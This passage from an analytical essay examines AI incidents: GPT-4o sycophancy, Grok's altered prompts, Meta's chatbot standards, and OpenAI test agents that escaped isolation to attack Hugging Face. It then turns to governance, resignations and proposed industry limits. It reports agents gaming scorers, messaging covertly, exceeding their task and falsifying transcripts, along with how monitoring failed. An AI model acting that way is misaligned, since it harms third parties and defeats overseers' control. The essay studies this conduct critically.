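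OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In a longer account, OpenAI said it would also test for sycophancy before each launch and block a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' opinions. Its next default model, GPT-5, was less likely to validate users. But in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI had improved its tests, but the commercial pressure that had favoured the April update remained.

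The update is an alignment failure under both framings. Because the Model Spec had set the target in advance, this judgement avoids Großmann's objection that many uses of the word "misalignment" infer it from harm. Under the technical framing, the failure lies in the reward signals and the release is a separate mistake, whereas under the organisational framing the release and the importance attached to return rates are part of the same failure. The mechanism resembles the one in El and Zou's experiment, except that the audience was real and at least one team noticed the problem in time.

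### Changes to Grok's instructions

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions publicly on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, animals or taxes. Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025) found no evidence that South Africa had organised killings of white farmers. xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI admitted this person had got round its review process. The company promised to publish its prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized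 modification'* adds that xAI did not disclose what happened to the staff involved.

xAI had given a similar explanation in February, when users discovered that Grok had instructions to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed a new employee who had not yet absorbed the company's culture. If one person could change the instructions without effective review in February, and another could do so in May, the review process was at least as much at fault as the employees.

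In a worse incident on 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, made antisemitic comments about people's surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". In its full explanation, reposted on a Dutch website as *Groks instructies*, xAI traced this to a software update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July that accidentally added old instructions to Grok's prompt. The company removed instructions selectively to find which ones contributed to the behaviour, and identified three. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. As a result, Grok tended to join in when a post was hateful. xAI switched Grok off on X after 16 hours.

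xAI's claim that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model" is only partly convincing. None of the three instructions asked for praise of Hitler, and a chatbot can be blunt and engaging without it. xAI concedes, in the apology quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), that the instructions led Grok to "ignore its core values in certain circumstances". Musk attributed the behaviour to Grok being too compliant and too eager to please. A model with firmer limits might have followed the same instructions without joining in the hatred. xAI's experiments could show which lines triggered the behaviour in its own model, but not how a different model would have responded.

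The accident also happened while xAI was deliberately changing Grok. Musk had complained for weeks that Grok repeated what the established media said. Over the holiday weekend before the incident, xAI told Grok in its published instructions to treat the media's viewpoints as biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". This instruction is not among the three lines that xAI blamed. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes tests in which the newspaper asked Grok the same questions under successive sets of instructions. By 11 July, xAI's changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, though Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion. This is good evidence that xAI was trying to change Grok's politics that week, though it is not evidence that anyone at the company wanted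 the antisemitic posts.

xAI's statement describes extensive testing before a release, including tests of the model and the system prompt together, but does not explain how the faulty update got through. Afterwards, the company deleted the old instructions, simulated the conversations that had gone wrong, and added further monitoring and checks. Members of a congressional task force wanted to know what had become of the earlier promises. In a letter published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), they asked which of the checks announced in May xAI had actually put in place.

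Later that month, xAI corrected a fault in its newer model, Grok 4. According to Simon Willison's blog, the company found that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, would search for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject, "to align itself with the company". xAI did not want this, even though a model that adopts its developer's opinions might seem aligned with the developer. The company changed the prompt to call for independent analysis.

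Under the technical framing, the May incident is hardly an alignment failure, because the model followed its prompt and the fault lay in poor control over who could edit that prompt. It is less clear whether Grok did what its operator wanted, since the xAI employee who wrote the instruction had no authority to add it. The July incident also involved the model's tendency to copy hateful posts, which counts as an alignment problem under both framings. Under the organisational framing, both incidents were part of the same failure to control changes to a product that millions of people could see.

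### Meta's written rules

Meta's chatbots may have behaved as the company's written policy allowed. *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows* (Global News, 2025) describes an internal Meta document that Reuters revealed in August 2025. The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages and set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the chatbots. It permitted chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", although it prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved the standards.

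Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed these passages after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He said the policies prohibited sexual roleplay between adults and minors, and admitted that the company had enforced them inconsistently.

The standards probably influenced the model's behaviour through training. If contractors judge a model's answers against the standards, they have no reason to mark down an answer that the standards allow, so training does not discourage it. But Reuters' report does not trace any particular conversation to the rules. The standards also acknowledged that acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", so they permitted such answers but did not require them. The base model may have learned the behaviour from its data, and the policy may only have left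 it in place.

Meta had earlier warnings. *Meta's AI chatbots were happy to make things sexual* (Nusca, 2025) describes a Wall Street Journal investigation that found the same behaviour in April, including in conversations with children. Meta changed the chatbots in response, but the written permission remained in place until August. Current and former employees told Reuters that the rules reflected the company's emphasis on getting people to use the chatbots more (RNZ, 2025). Two of them recalled meetings in 2024 at which Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, scolded product managers for being too cautious and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this.

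DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) also carries Reuters' summary of internal messages that emerged in January 2026 from a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general. In January 2024, Meta's head of child safety policy objected to a product that would let adults create romantic companions with the character of a minor, and the global head of safety agreed with him. According to a meeting summary from February, Zuckerberg wanted the rules to be "less restrictive than proposed". In March, one employee wrote that staff had pushed hard for parental controls but that the managers of the AI products had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg.

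The messages also contain evidence in Zuckerberg's favour. One employee reported that he wanted to block explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers and to stop adults from using underage characters for romance. Stone said the attorney general had cherry-picked the documents. Zuckerberg wrote none of those cited in the filing, so they show what employees understood him to want. They do establish that safety staff raised objections before or around the launch in early 2024, more than a year before the public learned of the rules.

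In August 2025, Meta made what a spokeswoman called "interim changes" and limited teenagers to chatbots for education and creativity (The Decoder, *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens*, 2025). It later gave its contractors stricter guidelines (Engadget, *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots*). In January 2026, it suspended all teenagers' access to AI companions until it had built a new version. A Senate inquiry led by Hawley (2025) demanded every draft of the standards to find out who had approved them and how long they had applied.

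If the approved standards expressed what Meta wanted, a chatbot that followed them achieved intent alignment but not social alignment. If Stone is right that the passages were an error, Meta gave its trainers the wrong target. Either way, better training would not have protected children, because it would only have made the model follow the standards more reliably. Supporters of the technical framing can therefore call this a bad product policy rather than an alignment failure, while for supporters of the organisational framing it is the clearest of the four examples.

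### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share models and data. OpenAI had given several models a set of difficult cybersecurity tasks, called ExploitGym, to measure what they could do. It ran the models with fewer safeguards than its public products have and intended each agent to work in isolation. But the agents found a way to leave messages for each other, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own.

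OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour, and they spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many of them had tasks impossible to complete honestly. They had obtained the answers by cheating but expected the automated scorer to check how, so they set out to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

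The agents' written reasoning shows that many recognised the attack as outside their assignment. Großmann quotes one that wrote "task impossible, peers doing it" and decided to continue. Others refused, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes some that called the activity unethical and withdrew from the group. Hugging Face's security team had to mount an emergency response, but the attack did no major damage to the company or its customers, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*.

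OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to four patterns: cheating to obtain a higher score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting one another's goals. It traces some of these to training. Attempts to cheat in complex ways became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and the training then reinforced them. The agents probably began communicating without permission because they generalised from exercises in which OpenAI had allowed agents to work together. One agent hesitated to do something unauthorised but went ahead when another agent told it to, apparently treating the message as permission.

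OpenAI also found failures of supervision. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, an internal team saw agents leaving messages and gaining internet access. By 4 July, the agents' activity had caused an outage. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, but the leaders who handled it did not know about the messages. Staff repaired the damage and testing resumed. OpenAI's alarms drew attention to the agents only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion.

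OpenAI had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after the incident by looking for the kinds of behaviour seen in it. OpenAI later found that running a model on ExploitGym with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software could reduce the model's tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The weights were the same, so the danger depended heavily on how OpenAI had chosen to run the model. OpenAI had a reason to reduce the safeguards, because a test of what a model can do is less useful if safeguards prevent it from trying.

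Part of the cause lay outside OpenAI. METR explains that ExploitGym included impossible tasks by mistake, because it is hard to tell in advance whether a given flaw can be exploited. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the attack were among these.

Afterwards, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It began rewarding models for stopping safely when a task is broken, and training them to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them. It also made monitoring compulsory for powerful models that use tools in training or testing, and set clearer rules for who must respond to an alert and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

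By the narrow definition, this is the clearest case of misalignment among the four incidents, because the agents knew they were exceeding their task and continued. METR classes it as a misalignment incident, a term that Großmann notes covers unauthorised behaviour whether or not it does harm. This classification describes the agents' behaviour and does not establish that engineering was the main cause, because OpenAI's investigation and plans for improvement were outside METR's remit. Under the organisational framing, the missing monitors and the warning that never reached the right people are also part of the failure.

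### Who writes the reports

Much of the evidence comes from the companies involved. xAI's statement is the only detailed account of events inside the company in July 2025, and in it xAI blames obsolete instructions rather than the deliberate changes made that same week. OpenAI was more critical of itself, but the findings about its supervision of the Hugging Face tests rest on its own account. METR did not see that account before publication and did not check it.

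METR's report was also less independent than a public inquiry would be. OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information, although METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except in places the investigators marked. The investigators write that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. The raw evidence was also imperfect because agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated.

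Sources from outside management have their own biases. New Mexico's attorney general chose the Meta documents to win a lawsuit, and employees who talk to journalists may be those who lost an argument inside the company. These sources are most useful where they contradict the company on a specific point, such as what OpenAI's testers had noticed.

Hindsight makes each decision look easier than it was, because people remember the warnings that proved right. If testers have vague doubts about ten updates and only one turns out badly, a company that acted on those doubts every time would prevent one failure and delay nine good updates. OpenAI does not report how often its testers had doubts about updates that caused no trouble, so we cannot tell how much weight their warning deserved in April 2025. The objections at Meta are easier to judge, because the safety staff explained what was wrong with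 the product and did not need to predict an accident.

A more serious difficulty is that well-managed near misses rarely become public, because a company that quietly cancels an update usually has no reason to publish a report. Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview is an exception. Suppose that training gives 100 models a bad habit, and managers catch 90 of them before release. The public sees ten failures, and in every one a manager let the model through. Bad management would appear to have caused every failure, although all 100 problems began in training and management prevented most of the harm. It is therefore unsurprising that all four incidents involved a questionable decision, and this alone cannot show that management causes more failures than technology does.

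### Whether any case had a single cause

None of the four incidents had a single cause. Grok's behaviour in May came closest because one instruction triggered it, but it also depended on a review process that an employee could bypass and a model that would raise the subject in an answer about baseball. For each incident, the table lists a technical change and an organisational change, either of which might have prevented or reduced the failure.

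| Incident | Technical change | Organisational change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Less weight on users' thumbs-up | Delaying the release because of testers' doubts |
| Grok, May 2025 | A model that sets aside instructions irrelevant to the question | A review that no single employee can bypass |
| Grok, July 2025 | A model that does not copy the tone of hateful posts | Testing the exact combination of instructions before it goes live |
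| Meta's chatbots | A filter that blocks romantic conversations with minors | Rejecting the passages when staff reviewed the standards |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Training that rewards an agent for stopping when a task is impossible | Running the monitors and passing on the warning from May |

Some of the technical changes are easier to make than others. OpenAI's engineers could reduce the weight of a reward signal within days, but nobody yet knows how to train an agent that will reliably stop in every situation where it should. Meta's engineers could probably have built the filter, but they would have needed managers who wanted it, and the approved standards allowed the conversations it would have blocked.

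## Studies of the people and companies that build AI

Case reports mostly describe companies when something has gone wrong. To find out how AI companies work the rest of the time, researchers have interviewed staff, surveyed experts and graded company policies. Some employees have also resigned and publicly explained why. Some of this evidence comes from people concerned with the harm that AI products do now, and some from people who fear losing control of more capable systems, two groups that don't often work together.

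### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the division between the two fields by looking at who writes papers with whom. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that matched at least one of 114 keywords for AI safety (such as "loss of control") or 102 for AI ethics, which covers subjects such as fairness and accountability. They then used a language model to remove papers that were not really about either field, which left 6,442. Only 609 of these matched keywords from both lists.

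Roytburg and Miller linked safety and ethics specialists who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with a single paper. They report that 83.1% of the links joined two people from the same field. The figure would have been about half if the specialists had chosen their co-authors at random.

The finding is also narrower than it sounds. The overall figure fits the separate figures for the two fields only if it excludes links to authors with a mixed record, who make up 51% of the network. An author needs just one matching keyword from the other field to count as mixed, so many of them may have little to do with that field. The study still shows that specialists in the two fields seldom collaborate with each other, but it doesn't show that four-fifths of all collaboration stays within one field.

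The study also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two fields. But the figure was still 53% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, so it mostly reflects how much any research network depends on a few prolific people. They acknowledge that researchers may read and use each other's work without writing papers together.

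The division affects who studies organisations. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers often trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers trace it to the institutions and history behind a system. Researchers who study how managers overrule their staff are therefore unlikely to write papers with those who study whether a model is deceiving its testers. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack had a similar gap, because METR's outside investigators examined the agents' behaviour while only OpenAI examined its own management. None of the twelve conferences is a management or information systems conference, so most researchers who specialise in organisations do not appear in the network.

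### Ethics staff without formal power

The next two interview studies come from AI ethics research. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with practitioners at major companies that develop or use AI. The interviews covered which company structures help or hinder "responsible AI" initiatives, which are meant to make companies more accountable for their algorithms, and which structures the practitioners would like to see instead. If structure matters in this way, the same initiative may succeed in one company and fail in another. For example, two banks might employ equally able people to check their AI savings assistants. If one of them reports to the board and the other to the manager whose launch she might delay, we would expect different results.

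*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a qualitative study of people who work on AI ethics in technology companies, found that policies, practices and outcomes were often "decoupled", meaning that a company can adopt a policy without changing what its employees do, or change what they do without improving the result. Companies put products and their performance measures first, and ethics staff had little formal authority, so they relied on personal influence. The study calls them "ethics entrepreneurs" because each had to win support for the work on their own. This often put them at high personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds.

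These findings explain how a company with a good policy and an able ethics team can still release a harmful product, but they do not show how often this happens. Employees who feel ignored have more reason to talk to a researcher than satisfied ones, and a manager who overruled them might describe the same decision differently. The interviewees also worked mainly on ethics, so the studies provide little evidence about what happens when a tester suspects that a model has a hidden goal.

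The sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025 is a more recent example of decoupling, because OpenAI's written rules discouraged sycophancy but its required tests did not measure it. OpenAI confirmed this in its own account, so the example does not depend on which employees agreed to talk to journalists.

### Agreement about good practice

Managers cannot easily plead that nobody had told them what to do. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, sent 50 statements about what companies building AGI should do to 92 experts from those companies, universities and civil society. They received 51 responses. Of the respondents, 98% agreed at least somewhat that companies should:

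- assess risks before deployment
- test models for dangerous capabilities
- let third parties audit their models
- restrict how people may use them
- have people deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour, which is known as red teaming

People who cared about the subject were probably more likely to reply. Even so, if everyone who did not reply had disagreed with one of these practices, about 54% of the 92 would still have supported it. The larger problem is that an expert can support risk assessments without saying how much delay they justify or who should be able to stop a launch after a bad result. The manager who released the savings assistant on schedule could have agreed with all five statements, since his bank had tested the assistant and he had read the results.

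### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) examines what companies do, as far as outsiders can tell. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies for the July 2026 edition, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts graded each company from A+ to F in each area, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so readers cannot see where the experts disagreed.

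Governance and accountability, one of the six areas, has four indicators. Three concern whistleblowing: whether a company publishes its policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who reported problems. The fourth is the company's legal structure and mandate.

| Company | Overall grade | Governance and accountability | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
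| Anthropic | C+ | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C− | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | No |
| xAI | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | No |

The experts' recommendations are more informative than the grades because they identify who holds power. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and the experts want to remove that ability. At Google DeepMind, the experts could not tell which internal body could halt a deployment without the executives' consent. xAI had no procedure linking a dangerous test result to the decision to deploy a model. Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but Meta undermined it by enforcing an agreement that forbade criticism of the company. This is another case of decoupling, which the experts could see because they looked at Meta's record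 as well as its policy.

A low grade may mean that a company behaves badly or that it says little about itself. The experts relied largely on public policies, research, news reports and company disclosures, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute's survey was meant to fill some of the gaps, and 16 of its 34 questions were about whistleblowing. A company that neither answers nor publishes its whistleblowing policy therefore leaves the experts with little to grade in most of the governance area. Answering also counts directly, but only as one of ten indicators of information sharing. Z.ai answered the survey and still failed on governance, while Alibaba Cloud passed without answering.

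If the index is meant to help the public hold companies to account, a company that discloses nothing deserves a low grade, whatever it does internally. But a lack of disclosure is much weaker evidence about which company is most likely to have an accident.

The index's experts ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broad range of tests and its work with outside testers. They used evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, but no outsider could have known about the internal warning in May. In July, soon after the index appeared, OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face. The experts had advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of using models internally before using them widely, which was close to the problem, but a C+ for risk assessment could not have shown that this particular test was unsafe.

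Anthropic's models also broke out of test environments that summer and gained access to real computer systems, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. The two companies with the highest grades therefore both had serious incidents. Both disclosed them, but a company with a lower grade for information sharing might not have, so we can't tell whether better governance prevents failures by comparing the grades with the number of known incidents.

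The index is useful for tracking companies' promises. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold, and some had made a pause depend on what competitors did. The evidence for these changes is in the companies' own documents, so it does not depend on the experts' opinions.

### What resignations can show

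Employees who resign can describe what published policies leave out. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems more capable than people, left in May 2024. He wrote on X that his team had struggled to get enough computing power and that products had taken priority over safety. This is an organisational complaint with a technical consequence, because researchers can't test new alignment methods without computing power. Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, so he may have had an interest in how the two companies compared, but that doesn't make his complaint false.

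*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces a statement by Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. His explanation was that many people at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood this well but believed they had to be first because nobody else would be careful.

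Coxon had less to gain than most critics or defenders of Anthropic. He left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, though he still owned shares in OpenAI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But he had worked at Anthropic for only four months, in pre-training rather than on the teams that test models or approve their release. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but feared that it would have to cut corners later. His account is good evidence of what his colleagues believed and the pressure they felt, but it does not identify a decision that made a model less safe.

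Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that two senior colleagues who stayed supported part of what the researcher wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and says Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, writes that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He says the companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

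These statements are valuable because they could embarrass an employer preparing to go public. They describe a technical problem, the lack of a reliable method, and an organisational one, the pressure to carry on without one.

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its framework for handling dangerous capabilities and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its leading models. In October 2026, he explained in The Atlantic why he had resigned. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), his main objection is to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. Robinson argues that this has become too dangerous as the systems have become more capable.

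Robinson does not blame his colleagues, whom he calls smart and hard-working. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes his proposal to learn from nuclear power plants, where slow planning and several layers of backup prevent one person's mistake from causing a disaster. Yudkowsky and others had already made similar demands of AI projects. The comparison is limited because engineers understand reactors well enough to know what each layer of backup has to withstand, whereas Robinson himself warns in his essay that AI's capabilities are advancing faster than researchers' understanding of alignment.

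OpenAI replied that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It also said it was tightening security in its testing systems and improving its monitoring. That same week, it cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests, which gives some support to its claim that it holds models back. One cancellation can't show that the tests are strict enough. It also doesn't fully answer Robinson's complaint, because the attack on Hugging Face happened during testing, and cancelling a launch would not have prevented it.

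Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition makes every leading company invest too little in safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck. He wants companies to report near misses and submit to independent assessment. He was about to join METR, which carries out such assessments, so he was recommending his next employer's work, though he may equally have taken the job because he already believed in that work.

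These accounts are less independent than their number suggests. Benton wrote that Coxon's resignation had made him want to say more, and Hubinger and Marks were responding to Coxon directly. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *AISN #81* how public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's post and grew further when chief executives called for a slowdown. That attention made it easier for others to speak and more likely that newspapers would report what they said.

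The number of resignations is also a poor guide to which company is the most dangerous. Suppose one in 50 employees who worry about catastrophe resigns publicly each year. A company with 500 such employees will have about ten resignations a year, while a company with ten will usually have none, even if it is more reckless. The AI Safety Index found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, so xAI may have few employees who would resign over safety.

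In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. The signatories had not resigned, so the letter offers a broader sample of opinion than statements from staff who left. The sample is still selective, because people who agreed with the letter were more likely to sign it, and some who agreed may not have signed for fear of harming their careers.

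### Leaving or staying

Employees who believe their company is taking unacceptable risks have to decide whether they can do more good by staying or leaving. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026), a pioneer of deep learning, urges them to leave. He argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejects the companies' argument that each must win because its rivals would behave worse.

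Bengio also draws on his own career, admitting that he played down the dangers of AI for years because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He says he is not judging those who stay, but asks them to reflect honestly on what they are part of. His experience is a fair warning, though it doesn't prove that anyone who stays is mistaken. He also has an interest of his own, since he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and he tells his readers that it needs people like them. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work.

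He acknowledges reasons to stay, above all that companies have far more information and resources than the public. How much this matters depends on the work. Someone who studies how models come to deceive their testers may need access to the most capable models. Someone who wants to delay a release needs to be there when the company decides. Suppose ten people decide on a release and six votes are needed to delay it. If six favour a delay and one of them resigns, the release will go ahead unless her replacement also favours a delay.

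Many safety researchers fear, as Benton puts it, that less conscientious people would take their places if they stopped. This is a reason to stay only if the researcher is more careful than her likely replacement and has enough influence for that to matter. If an equally careful person would replace her, her decision to stay or leave would affect neither the company's speed nor its safety. The interviews with ethics staff give some reason to doubt that careful employees have much influence, at least when they lack formal authority.

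People who leave AI companies can also make the competition worse. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 and presented their new company as the more responsible one. It now competes with OpenAI for the lead, and according to Coxon, its staff cannot get out of the race. Bengio's proposal avoids this problem if people go to a non-profit or an independent evaluator, but not if they start another company that needs to sell its models.

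### Limits that companies want to adopt together

Leaders of AI companies have also said what they think they cannot do alone. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits for the whole industry, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, called on developers to agree how far AI may exceed human intelligence and to put safeguards in place before each increase, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

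Pachocki suggests using perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next fragment of text after pre-training. A model that always split its probability equally between two fragments would have a perplexity of 2, and a better model has a lower one. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures, measured on private computer code that the company keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open problems in mathematics when the loss fell to about 0.76. Under the proposal, no company would go past a first limit until its monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a specified milestone.

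Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December with his company's figures and two objections. Each company measures the loss on its own code, so a loss of 0.76 at one company is not comparable with 0.76 at another. A limit on pre-training would also encourage companies to make their models more capable through reinforcement learning instead, which he thinks may be more dangerous. He compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, that have almost the same loss, about 0.904. On Anthropic's internal index of capability, GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. A limit based on loss would treat the two models the same, although later training had made o1 considerably more capable.

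Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost". The race models would predict this for a company that slows down while its rivals carry on, but OpenAI did not say how large this was. The pause also shows that a company can stop by itself for a time. Executives who say they can only slow down together may be describing a real constraint or excusing themselves from something difficult. Several of their companies' written policies now also make a pause conditional on competitors, which makes it more likely that the executives mean what they say, but not that they are right.

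The Future of Life Institute points out that the companies' calls earlier in 2026 for a joint pause did not specify what would trigger it, what would end it or who would decide. The November proposal does name a measure and a condition, but each company would score itself on code that nobody else can see. Neither of OpenAI's essays mentions an outside verifier, though Kaplan's reply suggests that outside evaluators could work inside the companies.

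Outside verification would reduce the information asymmetry between rivals. Governments may also have to act because, as Benton notes, companies that agree to restrain themselves together currently risk breaking antitrust law. Kaplan's objection about reinforcement learning is harder for managers or lawyers to resolve. Even if every company wanted to keep the agreement, researchers would first have to find a measure that also includes what a model gains after pre-training.
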